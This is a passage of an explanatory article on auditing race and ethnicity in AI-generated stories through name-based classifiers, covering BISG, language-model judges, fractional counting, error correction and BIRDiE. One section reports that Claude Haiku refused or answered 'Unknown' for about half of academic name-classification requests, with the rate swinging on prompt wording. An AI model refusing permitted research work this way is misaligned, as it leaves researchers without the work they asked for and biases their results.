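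### Groups that the tables barely register

The tools have no category for some groups. The 2,000 North Carolina voters outside the four main groups included about 520 American Indians and 280 multiracial people, and the rest had chosen "Other". None of the classifiers that Pipal and colleagues tested could return a correct label for these voters. Among those it labelled, surname-only WRU classified 71% as White.

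Even a tool with a residual category may rarely assign anyone to it. Chalavadi and colleagues cite Argyle and Barber's finding that BISG misses 99% of people who belong to "Other". The problem also extends beyond names. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* (Kidane Gebremeskel, Meeks and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 24 US states and Puerto Rico in which existing datasets misclassified over 80% of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. Those datasets had obtained race in various ways, including imputation.

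Small groups are also easy to lose during data preparation. While combining voter files, Chalavadi and colleagues found that a programming error had dropped 81,042 Native American records from Georgia. Their corrected model still places Native Americans in "Other" and merges Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders with Asians. An auditor who uses such a model's probabilities cannot report on either group separately.

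US statistics have traditionally counted Middle Eastern and North African people as White, so a name table that uses the traditional categories has no separate group for them. People called Ahmed are instead split among the White, Black, Asian and other groups according to the category each person chose. In the classroom stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, Ahmed appeared only as a struggling student. With such a table, some of those characters would be counted as struggling White students, and including them in the White total would hide part of the disparity.

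Multiracial people are hard to represent as probabilities. If a name's probabilities are 50% White and 50% Asian, they are meant to show uncertainty about which group a bearer belongs to, but they would be the same if every bearer had one White and one Asian parent and checked one of the two boxes at random. Tables with a multiracial category only partly avoid this confusion, since many people of mixed ancestry do not choose that category. Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues cite a US survey in which an estimated 61% of adults with a multiracial background did not describe themselves as multiracial.

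#### Why a low score may mean nothing

For American Indian characters, the arithmetic of name probabilities limits what an audit can detect. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person with a given name is American Indian are

P(AI | name) ÷ P(not AI | name) = [P(name | AI) ÷ P(name | not AI)] × [P(AI) ÷ P(not AI)]

where AI stands for American Indian or Alaska Native. The last factor is tiny. In Florida's voter file, where the group's share is 0.3%, a name must be about 37 times as common among American Indians as among everybody else to reach a probability of 10%, and about 330 times as common to reach 50%. The higher share in the 2020 Census table, 0.7%, lowers these requirements to about 16 and 140 times. For comparison, a name needs to be only about seven times as common among Black people as among everybody else to reach 50% in the Census table.

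If a table gives no name more than a 10% probability of being American Indian, then a cast made up entirely of American Indian characters will be estimated as at most 10% American Indian. If those characters have ordinary names like John and Sarah, as many real American Indians do, the estimate will be about 0.4%, the same as for a cast with those names and no American Indians.

The limit also affects a cast that represents the group fairly. In a cast of 1,000 characters, for example, the model might describe 13 as American Indian, matching the 1.3% share that Shieh and colleagues use as their reference. The other 987 might have names with an average American Indian probability of 0.4%.

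| Cast | Fractional count | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No American Indian characters | 4.0 | 0.31 |
| 13, with ordinary names (0.4%) | 4.0 | 0.31 |
| 13, with the most distinctive names possible (10%) | 5.2 | 0.40 |

A proportional cast would therefore appear to have at most 40% of the American Indian characters it should have. The ratios of 0.24 to 0.34 that Shieh and colleagues report are in the range one would expect whether the group was absent or was present under ordinary names.

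The highest value a name can have depends on the table. Hardly any name in the audit by Shieh and colleagues exceeds 10%, but their table is unpublished, so outsiders cannot look up its highest value. An auditor who uses the Census first-name table can easily find that value, and should report both it and the highest value among the names the model used. Some surnames, such as Locklear, are far more informative, but stories rarely include surnames.

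A better check is to test the method on characters whose race or ethnicity is known. The auditor could ask the same model for stories about characters whom the prompt identifies as American Indian, extract their names and calculate the group's score. If these characters score about the same as those in the open-ended stories, the auditor cannot use names to measure how often that group appears and has to rely on explicit mentions of race or ethnicity in the stories.

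The same thing can happen wherever a minority shares the majority's names. When Dasanaike used a language model to classify a sample of Costa Rican voters, it labelled 0.2% as Indigenous, compared with 2.4% in the census.

### Language models as name classifiers

Language models learn from text that often mentions people's names together with their ethnicity, nationality or religion, so an auditor can prompt a model to infer which group a name suggests instead of looking the name up in a table. A model can use a full name, even one too rare for any table, and the auditor can choose categories that no census has recorded.

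The abstract of Dasanaike's first paper reports accuracy of up to 84.7% for language models and 68.2% for BISG, but these figures come from different samples. The 84.7% comes from a sample of 300 Florida voters, on which BISG scored 79.8%. On the main Florida sample of 10,000 voters, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 83.8% and BISG 68.2%.

The comparison on the larger sample still favours the language model, which was given first and middle names that BISG was not. Dasanaike's later paper adds a version of BISG that uses these names, and the language model's lead shrinks to about six points. The table shows how many voters in each group the methods identified correctly in the Florida sample. All the methods also used the voter's county.

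| Method | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG, surname only | 86.8% | 48.8% | 88.8% | 48.5% | 68.2% |
| BISG with first and middle names | 91.5% | 67.0% | 93.1% | 60.4% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.6% | 48.9% | 91.4% | 51.2% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 72.2% | 91.6% | 61.6% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 88.4% | 81.7% | 92.3% | 72.8% | 83.8% |

The improvement is largest for Black and Asian voters, the groups on which BISG performs worst. Gemini's accuracy also depends much less on the address than BISG's does. It was 82.8% without the county, which is encouraging for audits of stories, although Gemini was given surnames here and most story characters don't have one.

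GPT-4.1 mini, however, recognised no more Black voters than BISG did from surnames. Dasanaike then tested 35 models on smaller samples from Florida, North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina. Thirty beat surname-only BISG in all four states. With each model at its lowest reasoning setting, only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the version of BISG with first and middle names in all four. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-6 Luna, for example, scored below GPT-4o in every state.

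More reasoning sometimes made the labels much less accurate. GPT-5.4 mini labelled 73% of the voters correctly with reasoning switched off, but only 33% at a high reasoning setting. At that setting it labelled 91% of the voters as White, although only a quarter were. An auditor who used this setting on a balanced cast would report that cast as 91% White.

Memorisation of public voter files is unlikely to explain the models' advantage over BISG. Dasanaike found that the advantage also held in Alabama and South Carolina, whose files are never posted publicly, and that the models did as well on people who had registered after the models' training data ended.

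A model still usually returns a single answer, and this hard label has all the problems described earlier. Some models also output the probabilities they assign to possible answers, but these are not necessarily calibrated. GPT-4o's probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.16 in Florida, compared with 0.10 for BISG. Dasanaike reduced the error to 0.03 by training a simple classifier on labels from a language model, so an auditor can obtain usable probabilities with some extra work.

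### When the model does not answer

Pipal and colleagues obtained less favourable results than Dasanaike, partly because they let the models answer "Unknown", whereas Dasanaike's prompt offered only racial categories and "Other". The difference matters most for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which assigned a usable race to only 50.5% of voters in the four main groups.

| Group | Voters labelled by Haiku | Correct among those labelled | Correct among all |
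|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32.5% | 93.9% | 30.5% |
| Black | 25.0% | 67.2% | 16.8% |
| Hispanic | 81.8% | 94.4% | 77.2% |
| Asian | 70.6% | 88.9% | 62.8% |

Haiku was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest figure for any tool in the study, but mostly because of which names it labelled. Pyethnicity was right about 90.0% of the same voters, and its accuracy rose to 94.1% on the half of its predictions with the highest confidence. The names Haiku left unlabelled were harder, and pyethnicity was right about only 66.6% of them. Among all Black voters, Haiku correctly identified about as few as surname-only WRU did.

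Dropping unlabelled characters changes the cast's apparent make-up. A cast of 1,000 might have 600 White, 130 Black, 200 Hispanic and 70 Asian characters, with full names like those of the voters. At Haiku's labelling rates, about 441 of them would receive a label. Even if every label were correct, the labelled characters would be 37% Hispanic and 7% Black, compared with 20% and 13% of the full cast. Pipal and colleagues find that missing labels also bias estimates of differences between groups.

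Haiku explicitly refused to label about 21% of the voters in the full sample and answered "Unknown" for 29%. The share it labelled depended heavily on how the request was written. In a trial on 200 voters, Haiku labelled 50% with the standard instruction, 82% when the researchers explained that the work was academic, and 1% when they asked for "ethnic or cultural background" instead. The academic explanation also lowered accuracy on the labelled names from 80% to 61%, so Haiku seems to have guessed at names it would otherwise have left unlabelled. In a separate test, adding the voter's county reduced the share it labelled from 53.8% to 31.1%, even though the county makes the answer easier to infer. The county may have made the request look more like a question about an identifiable person.

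The instruction described every name, including the voters' names, as belonging to an academic author. American academics are more likely than voters to be White or Asian, so this description may have influenced the labels, but the study does not measure by how much.

Language models had a clearer advantage on names from many countries. Pipal and colleagues took 300 authors cited in political science journals, deliberately including many difficult cases, and had a research assistant record each author's apparent race from public profiles. Haiku agreed with the assistant on 89.5% of the authors that both had classified, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 88.7%. Rethnicity, which was trained on American voters, scored 55.8%, down from 73.7% in North Carolina. But after the sample was weighted to represent all cited authors, Haiku and surname-only WRU were almost equally accurate, at 94.3% and 94.6%, and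 each labelled about two-thirds of the authors. The language models' advantage comes mainly from unusual names, which may be rare in stories where most characters have names like Sarah and John.

### One model judging another

An auditor who uses one language model to classify the names in another model's stories risks circularity, because both models have learned from much the same text and may share the same associations. If both treat an unmarked name as White by default, the model writing the stories will use such names freely and the classifier will label them as White. This agreement is not evidence of how real bearers of the names identify or what readers perceive.

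Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. If the claim is about the race a model "intended", the model's own associations are what matter, so it makes sense to use the same model as the judge. For claims about real people or readers, the auditor needs to check the judge's labels against self-reports or a survey, as with labels from a table.

A second judge would not provide much independent confirmation, because different classifiers tend to fail on the same people, namely those whose names are more typical of another group. Haiku and Gemini gave the same racial label to 93.9% of the political scientists in the sample whom both had labelled. Among the North Carolina voters whom pyethnicity got wrong, the three language models that Pipal and colleagues tested were right about only 11% to 21% of those they labelled.

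The risk increases if the judge reads the whole story. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 211 short biographical texts and varied only the first names to suggest different groups. Nineteen language models answered yes-or-no questions about the people described. Eighteen of the 19 rated people with Black names as self-disciplined less often than people with White names, with an average gap of 6 percentage points. Eighteen also judged people with Hispanic names to be poor more often, by 2.2 points.

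These effects are mostly small. Only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though the direction was often the same in nearly every model. Törnberg also selected names that a language model places especially close to phrases such as "Black American community", so more ordinary names might produce weaker effects. The differences did not always disadvantage minorities, since all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names.

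Even a small bias matters if an auditor uses a model to rate how stories portray their characters. If two sets of stories were identical apart from the names, the rating model could still score the Black characters as less self-disciplined, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the difference to the model that wrote the stories. Shieh and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of roles because their prompts determined which role was dominant.

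A judge that associates Hispanic names with poverty may also be readier to label an ambiguous character as Hispanic if the story makes her poor. This would create or exaggerate the link between race and role that the audit is supposed to measure. Törnberg did not test whether a character's circumstances change the race that a model infers. An auditor can prevent this bias by giving the judge only the names. The judge would then miss that a story describes a character named John as Black, so a separate step has to extract explicit statements of race from the stories.

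## From name probabilities to group shares and gaps

Once every name has a probability, the auditor can estimate a share, such as the percentage of characters who are Black, or a gap, such as the difference between how often Black and White characters get the subordinate role. Shares and gaps need separate treatment because a counting method that estimates shares accurately can miss most of a gap.

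### Hard labels, thresholds and fractions

Besides hard labels and fractional counting, many researchers use a threshold. They label a person only if one group's probability reaches, say, 90%, and leave everyone else out. This excludes members of some groups much more often than members of others.

Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, tested thresholds on about 1.6 million US-based first authors of scientific articles published between 2008 and 2019. They used the Census surname table and the first names from mortgage applications, separately and in several combinations. With a 90% threshold, every version severely undercounted Black authors and most versions overcounted White ones. Rescaling the mortgage data to the Census base rates did not fix the undercount of Black authors.

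This happens because groups differ in how many of their members have distinctive names. In the Census table, 91.6% of people named Washington are Black, so a Black author called Washington passes the threshold. Most Black Americans share their surname with a larger number of White people, so a high threshold excludes them. A lower threshold includes more of them but labels many as White. The researchers also looked up 300 authors online and judged their race from photographs and biographies. Labels for Black authors were often wrong or uncertain at probabilities between 70% and 80%, and more reliable above 90%. A high threshold therefore gives the most reliable individual labels but leaves out most Black authors.

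Kozlowski and colleagues had no self-reported race for these authors, so they measured the undercount against a fractional count based on surnames, which they considered the closest available approximation to the truth. Their comparison shows that thresholds and fractions disagree in a consistent direction, but not how far either is from the real figures. Pipal and colleagues report that using BISG with a threshold undercounts Black people by about 19% and overcounts White people by 16%, figures they attribute to a different 2022 article by Kozlowski, *Intersectional inequalities in science*.

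Florida's voter file records self-reported race, which lets researchers check estimates against it. Chasalow and colleagues calculated standard BISG probabilities for every voter in the state and used them to estimate the electorate's racial make-up. Hard labels overestimated the White share by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities underestimated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8, and it reduced the average error across five groups from 2.3 points to 1.0. These probabilities used each voter's census block as well as the surname, so auditors of stories should not expect the same accuracy, because they have no addresses.

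### What fractional counting does to an unusual cast

The names of Florida's voters occur in roughly the proportions that the tables assume. Names in a generated cast may occur in very different proportions, and an invented example with two names shows the effect.

Suppose a population is 80% White and 20% Black. Name A belongs to 95% of White people and 50% of Black people, and everybody else has name B. Of every 100 people, 76 are White with name A, 10 are Black with name A, 4 are White with name B and 10 are Black with name B. The name probabilities are therefore

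P(Black | A) = 10 ÷ 86 = 11.6%
P(Black | B) = 10 ÷ 14 = 71.4%

Suppose a model writes casts with different racial make-ups, but the characters in each group have the two names in the same proportions as that group does in the population. The last three columns give each method's estimate of the Black share.

| True Black share | Characters with name B | Fractional counting | Hard labels | 80% threshold |
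|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 14.6% | 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 17.3% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 20% | 14% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| 100% | 50% | 41.5% | 50% | 0% |

The 80% threshold is useless here because it would make even an entirely Black cast appear entirely White. It counts characters with name A as White because they are 88.4% likely to be White, and it excludes characters with name B because they fall short of 80%.

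Fractional counting is exactly right when the cast matches the population, and pulls every other cast towards it. For two groups, the size of the pull follows from a simple formula. Let π be the Black share of the table's population and θ the true Black share of the cast. Then

measured share = π + λ × (θ − π)

where λ is the average probability of being Black among Black people minus the average among White people. In the example λ is 41.5% − 14.6%, or about 0.27, so any departure from 20% appears at about a quarter of its real size. A cast with half the expected number of Black characters gets a representation ratio of 0.87 instead of 0.5. If names identified race perfectly, λ would be 1 and nothing would shrink. If they carried no information, λ would be 0 and every cast would seem to match the population.

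Hard labels are not guaranteed to be accurate when a group's share of the cast matches its share of the population. In the example, they are right only when the cast is about 9% Black, and they do well in the second row because its cast happens to be close to that share. An auditor who saw only that row might wrongly conclude that hard labels are the better method.

Pipal and colleagues drew a North Carolina sample that is 25% Black by design, about twice the national share, and the results are much like those in the example. Averaging the surname-only probabilities gave a Black share of 15%, most of the way from the true 25% to the roughly 12% in the Census table. Surname-only hard labels gave 5.5%. Better information about each person reduced the error, as the formula predicts. Adding county or neighbourhood brought the averages to within 3 points of the true share, and the averages from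 pyethnicity, which uses full names, were 0.3 points off.

If the assumptions hold, a fractional count that differs from the population is evidence of a real difference, which is larger than the measured one. The method is then conservative, but generated stories may not meet those assumptions.

The table of name probabilities has to come from the same population that the auditor uses as the reference. Otherwise the count is biased towards the group's share in the table's population, and a cast that matches the reference will seem to differ from it. In the audit by Shieh and colleagues, Florida's small Asian share produces part of the Asian shortfall in this way.

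For the fractional count to be accurate, the model also has to name its characters the way real people in each group are named. If it gives every White character name A and every Black character name B, a cast that is only 14% Black gets a fractional count of exactly 20%, which hides a real shortage of Black characters. A model that gives distinctive names only to its Black characters can therefore look more inclusive than it is.

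With more than two groups, the estimated count for one group can change even when its membership does not. A person with a name common among White people, such as John, has a small probability of being Black, while a person with a name like Wei has almost none. If a model replaces some White characters with Asian ones and keeps the same Black characters, the measured Black share falls.

### Correcting the count with an error matrix

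An auditor who knows how often the method makes each kind of mistake can try to work backwards from the measured shares to the true ones. This requires an error matrix, which lists, for each true group, the proportion of its members who receive each label. Xin and colleagues state that the expected number of people under each label equals the error matrix multiplied by the true numbers in each group. Multiplying the observed numbers by the inverse of the matrix therefore gives an estimate of the true numbers.

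In the two-name example, hard labels call 5% of White people and 50% of Black people Black. With θ again as the true Black share,

labelled Black share = 0.05 × (1 − θ) + 0.50 × θ

and therefore

θ = (labelled Black share − 0.05) ÷ (0.50 − 0.05)

The correction changes a labelled share of 9.5% to 10%, the correct share. An auditor can correct a fractional count the same way, using the average probabilities of 14.6% and 41.5% in place of 5% and 50%, and get the same answer. With several groups, the auditor solves one equation per group.

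The correction can bring an estimate much closer to the true share, but it can also magnify small errors. In North Carolina, surname-only WRU labelled 16.7% of Black voters and 2.3% of White voters as Black. If we apply the White rate to everyone who isn't Black, the labelled share of 5.5% becomes (5.5 − 2.3) ÷ (16.7 − 2.3), or 22%. The true share is 25%, although the error rates here come from the same voters whose share we are estimating. Each percentage point of error in the labelled share changes the corrected share by about 7 points. For American Indian characters, whose names the tables hardly distinguish from anyone else's, the divisor would be close to zero and the result meaningless.

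More fundamentally, the correction works only if error rates measured on real people also hold for characters, so a model must give its Black characters the same mix of names as the real Black people behind the matrix. Suppose the cast is 20% Black but the model gives 90% of its Black characters name B instead of 50%. Hard labels then give a Black share of 22%, which is nearly right, and the correction changes it to 38%. If the model instead names every character A, the corrected Black share is minus 11%. The auditor can tell from a negative share that no mixture of the real groups could have produced these names, but cannot tell from 38% that anything is wrong.

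An auditor could instead build the error matrix from stories in which the model has to state each character's race. The corrected shares would then describe the races the model would state for its characters. But a prompt that mentions race may produce more distinctive names, so the auditor should compare these names with those in open-ended stories that happen to state a character's race.

### Why gaps behave differently

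Most of the harmful patterns in the audits are gaps. The subordination ratio, for example, compares a group's share of subordinate characters with its share of dominant ones. Fractional counting pulls both shares towards the group's share of the population, which pulls the ratio towards 1. In the two-name example, if 30% of subordinate characters and 10% of dominant ones are Black, the true ratio is 3, but fractional counting gives 22.7% ÷ 17.3%, or 1.3.

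Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when such shrinkage occurs. They consider an outcome Y, such as approval for a loan, and ask how its average differs between two groups when the analyst has only probabilities of group membership. The weighted estimator, which applies fractional counting to outcomes, takes everyone's outcome and weights it by the person's probability of belonging to the group:

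estimated average for group r = Σ pᵢᵣ Yᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢᵣ

Here pᵢᵣ is person i's probability of belonging to group r. With a very large sample and correct probabilities, the error of this estimate is

− E[Cov(1(R = r), Y | Z)] ÷ P(R = r)

where Z is the information behind the probabilities, such as a name, and 1(R = r) equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The covariance measures whether, among people with the same name, members of the group have higher outcomes than the rest.

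Suppose that among people named Joy, lenders approve White applicants more often than Black ones. The weighted estimator applies the average approval rate for all Joys to both groups, so it misses that part of the gap. If lenders approve White and Black Joys at the same rate, the covariance is zero and the estimate is correct. Chen and colleagues note that the covariance is automatically zero when an algorithm produces the outcome and the probabilities account for every input the algorithm used.

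The error from hard labels is more complicated and can go in either direction. Chen and colleagues give an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The high-income one has 70 members of the advantaged group and 30 of the disadvantaged group, and the low-income one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. If the analyst labels everyone by their neighbourhood's majority group, the gap appears to be 100 points. The weighted estimator gives the correct 40 because approval here depends only on the neighbourhood.

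In their second example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, though people with high incomes still do better overall. The true gap is 10 points, but hard labels give 46 and, by the same arithmetic, the weighted estimator gives about 18. The weighted estimator can therefore also overstate a gap when the disadvantaged group does better than others with the same proxy.

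The researchers then examined about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included the applicants' reported race. They estimated race from the applicant's census tract alone. Thresholds overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%, and tended to make the overstatement worse. Applicants in heavily Black tracts had lower approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere, so the applicants who met the threshold were not typical of their group.

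The same could happen with names. If a model gives struggling roles mainly to Black characters with very distinctive names, and treats Black characters with ordinary names more like its White characters, a threshold will keep only those with distinctive names and exaggerate the gap.

### Similar results for insurance prices and advertisements

Some analysts put hard labels into a regression, which lets them hold other factors constant. Xin and colleagues studied how this affects estimated racial gaps in car insurance premiums, using about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They assigned each voter the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same postal code. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than White voters' when the analysis used self-reported race, and $3.42 higher when it used BIFSG labels.

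Mislabelling alone would have reduced the gap. About 74% of the voters labelled Black were Black and 22% were White, so their average mixes the premiums of both groups. The voters labelled White also included some Black voters. If everyone paid the average premium of their true group, voters labelled Black would pay on average $2.08 more than voters who were actually White, and those labelled White would pay $0.37 more. The $1.71 difference matches the figure Xin and colleagues obtained by regression.

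The actual result was larger because the mistakes weren't random. BIFSG uses location to infer race, and insurers use it to set prices. The Black voters it labelled correctly and the White voters it mislabelled as Black tended to live in places with different prices from the places where it labelled people White. Labels still overstated the gap after adjustment for age, gender, and the postal code's income, poverty and unemployment, giving 2.27 compared with 1.74 by self-report. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the unadjusted gaps were smaller with labels than with self-reports. So an analyst can't assume that labels always shrink a gap, even within one dataset.

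Imana, Korolova and Heidemann reach a firmer conclusion about one audit design in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*. An auditor pays a platform to show two advertisements to the same audience at the same time, then compares the percentage of each advertisement's viewers who are Black. Running the advertisements together removes influences that affect both, such as who is online. The audience contains equal numbers of people labelled Black and White, but some of the labels are wrong.

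The researchers prove that wrong labels always make the measured skew smaller than the true skew, unless the platform favours neither group, in which case the measured skew is still zero. For example, if the true difference between the two advertisements is 6.5 percentage points, 30% of the people labelled Black are not Black, and 10% of those labelled White are Black, their formulas give a measured difference of 3.8 points. With a small audience, this difference may not be statistically significant, so the auditor could miss real discrimination. The researchers propose using known error rates to estimate the platform's skew from the totals it reports, a method related to the error-matrix correction.

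The proof assumes that delivery depends on people's true race. If the platform responded directly to names or addresses, people the auditor labelled correctly might be treated differently from the rest of their group, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

Pairing is also useful for stories, because if a model chooses names in the same proportions for two roles, the measured gap is zero whatever table the auditor uses. A comparison between roles, or between two models, therefore depends less on a table's base rates than a comparison with the US population does. But two roles can have different names without differing in racial make-up, for instance if a model gives doctors more old-fashioned names than patients.

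### How BIRDiE recovers a gap

Weighting assumes that race is unrelated to the outcome once we know a person's name and address. This is implausible for most real-life outcomes. Among people called Smith in the same town, for example, Black voters are more likely than White voters to be Democrats. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, instead assume that surname doesn't help predict the outcome once we know a person's race and where they live. A White Smith and a White Thomas in the same area would then be equally likely to register as Democrats.

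Leaving location aside, this assumption implies for every surname s that

P(Y | s) = Σ P(Y | r) × P(r | s)

where the sum runs over the groups. The analyst can observe how often people with each surname have the outcome, and BISG supplies P(r | s). Only the group rates P(Y | r) are unknown. There are thousands of surnames and only a handful of groups, so there are many more equations than unknowns.

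For large datasets, their method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), starts from a guess at the group rates and repeats two steps until the rates stop changing. It first updates each person's race probabilities using the outcome. For example, suppose there are only two groups, and 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters are Democrats. If a voter with a 40% probability of being Black turns out to be a Democrat, that probability rises to about 71%. BIRDiE then recalculates the group rates with the updated probabilities. It does not solve the equations directly because sampling error could then produce rates below 0% or above 100%.

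BIRDiE's developers tested it on North Carolina's voter file, where White and Black voters differed by 54.6 percentage points in Democratic registration. Weighting by BISG probabilities estimated the gap at 24.1 points, less than half its real size. The developers' preferred version of BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5 points.

Pipal and colleagues ran a separate test on the North Carolina sample described earlier. Among voters whose party they could match, 20.4% of White voters and 73.3% of Black voters were Democrats, so the true gap (White minus Black) was −0.529.

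| Method | Estimated gap | Compared with the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, from eight tools or combinations of tools | −0.185 to −0.338 | 36% to 65% too small |
| Weighting, with four sets of probabilities | −0.103 to −0.222 | 58% to 81% too small |
| BIRDiE, with three sets of BISG probabilities | −0.541 to −0.558 | 0.012 to 0.029 too large |

Every hard-label and weighted estimate of the gap was much too small, and the choice between these methods and BIRDiE mattered more than the choice of classifier. Weighting generally underestimated the gap more than hard labels did, even though it usually estimated the Black share better. An auditor who chooses weighting because it is better for shares therefore can't assume it is also better for gaps.

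The surname-only version of BIRDiE understated the gap by about 0.09 to 0.12 when Pipal and colleagues let the relationship between race and party vary by county, apparently because each county had too few voters to separate the groups. BIRDiE also didn't correct the group shares. With surname-only probabilities, it estimated the Black share of the sample at 15%, hardly better than simple averaging.

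Missing labels cause a different kind of error. Black voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years younger than White voters, but among the voters whom Claude Haiku labelled, the gap appeared to be more than 10 years. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were older, with an average age of 55.0 compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. Leaving them out accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 years of error in the gap. An error matrix can't correct this, because it records how often Haiku labels Black voters but not which ones. Using pyethnicity's labels for the unlabelled voters reduced the error in the age gap to about a tenth of a year, but the combined labels still understated the gap in party registration by half.

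Dropping unlabelled names could distort a comparison between roles in the same way, if a model gives older or higher-status characters less distinctive names.

### When the name and the role come together

BIRDiE's success with voters may not extend to audits of stories. Voters have their surnames long before they choose a party, but a language model produces the name and the role in the same text, and in many prompts the role is already fixed when the model supplies the name. McCartan and colleagues warn that BIRDiE's assumption fails when people are treated differently because of their names, as can happen when a manager reads paper applications without seeing the applicants. In that case, weighting is the better method as long as the probabilities use everything the manager saw.

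The two-name example shows how much this matters. Suppose the cast matches the population, and 60% of characters with name B get the subordinate role, compared with 40% of those with name A.

| Method | Black characters in the subordinate role | White characters in the subordinate role | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 50% | 41% | 9 points |
| Hard labels | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Solving BIRDiE's equations | 69.6% | 36.1% | 33 points |

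If the role depends only on the name, the true gap is 9 points and BIRDiE's estimate is almost four times too large. If it depends only on race, the true gap is 33 points, and weighting shrinks it by a factor of 0.27, as it did the shares. If both matter and work in the same direction, the true gap is between 9 and 33 points. The stories are identical in each case, so generating more of them can't show which estimate is correct.

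The audit by Shieh and colleagues allows a partial check of whether roles depend on race alone. If they did, names with similar racial probabilities should have similar roles. The Florida table gives Maria and Liz similar probabilities of being Hispanic, but Llama 2 usually gave Maria subordinate roles and Liz dominant ones. Either the model associates roles with particular names, or the Florida figure for Liz does not match the racial associations the model has for that name. BIRDiE would be unreliable in either case.

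BIRDiE's assumption also fits first names less well than surnames. Parents choose first names, and their choices reflect their education and the fashions of the time. A model that has learned this pattern could give DaQuan and Jabari different roles because of the social class each name suggests, which BIRDiE assumes does not happen.

The appropriate method depends on what the auditor means by a character's race. If the claim is a statistical association, meaning how roles would differ among real people with the same names, race is by definition a random draw from the table's entry for the name, and the role adds no information about that draw. Under this definition, the covariance in the formula from Chen and colleagues is zero, so weighting gives the right answer without correction. The 9 points in the example are then the full gap, because the characters have no race apart from the one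 their names imply.

Weighting by name probabilities may not capture the race a model "intended" for a character. The model might associate a struggling student called Joy with one group and a star student called Joy with another, and weighting would miss this difference. BIRDiE could in principle recover it, but only under an assumption that the example of Maria and Liz makes doubtful. An auditor can avoid the problem by comparing roles among characters whose race the model states.

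If readers judge a character's race from the name alone, weighting each name by the share of readers who perceive it as Black or Hispanic gives the gap they encounter. If the role also influences them, so that they picture a struggling Joy as Black more often than a successful one, this weighting will understate the gap. The survey would then have to show respondents the names within the stories, with some seeing Joy as the star and others as the student who needs help.

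## When a model reuses or invents names

A sum of name probabilities can be accurate for a real population even if many of the probabilities are wrong. Florida's voters, for example, have hundreds of thousands of different first names, so a table's overestimates for some names tend to cancel its underestimates for others. If a model gives a fifth of its characters the same name, an error in that name's probability affects a fifth of the characters, and errors for the other names are unlikely to cancel it.

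### How few names a model uses

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured this repetition in 44,782 stories by 20 models, many of them small, in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five elements given to the model as words or pictures. Of the 88,919 characters extracted, only 57,878 have proper names. Most of the others have only a role, such as "the detective", and a name-based audit would miss them.

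Their main measure is the collision probability, the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N characters, it is

C = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) ÷ [N(N − 1)]

Without any instruction about names, C averaged 7.3%. This average excludes Llama 3.3 70B, which used proper names in only 12% of its stories. If a cast used V names equally often, two characters would match with a probability of about 1 ÷ V, so 1 ÷ C gives an effective number of names, here about 14. The models used 75 different names on average, but the most common name accounted for about 21% of characters and the top five for 45.5%.

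| Model and input | Collision probability | Effective number of names | Most common name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, words | 18.8% | 5 | Elias |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, words | 13.5% | 7 | Elara |
| Gemma 3 27B, words | 9.1% | 11 | Tiber |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, words | 3.8% | 26 | Mira |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, pictures | 1.4% | 71 | Leo |

Each of these figures comes from a single run of about 200 stories, so a second run could give somewhat different results. The figures also pool four languages. The models repeated names most in English, where 18.0% of characters were named Elara. The most common name among US births in 2008, Jacob, accounted for only 0.7%, so the effective number of names was well above 100.

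Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found similar repetition with much simpler prompts, such as "Write a story." Elias appeared in 26.5% of 20,000 stories from four models, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Per word, Elias was about 900 times as common as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. They also used small models, but report that larger models from the same families write similar stories.

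The 2023 models also reused names, though more ordinary ones. In the audit by Shieh and colleagues, Sarah, John, Emily, Maria, Jake and Sara are so common that two randomly drawn first names match more than 4% of the time. The 2,928 first names therefore provide no more variety than about 25 equally common names would.

### Why more stories do not narrow the error

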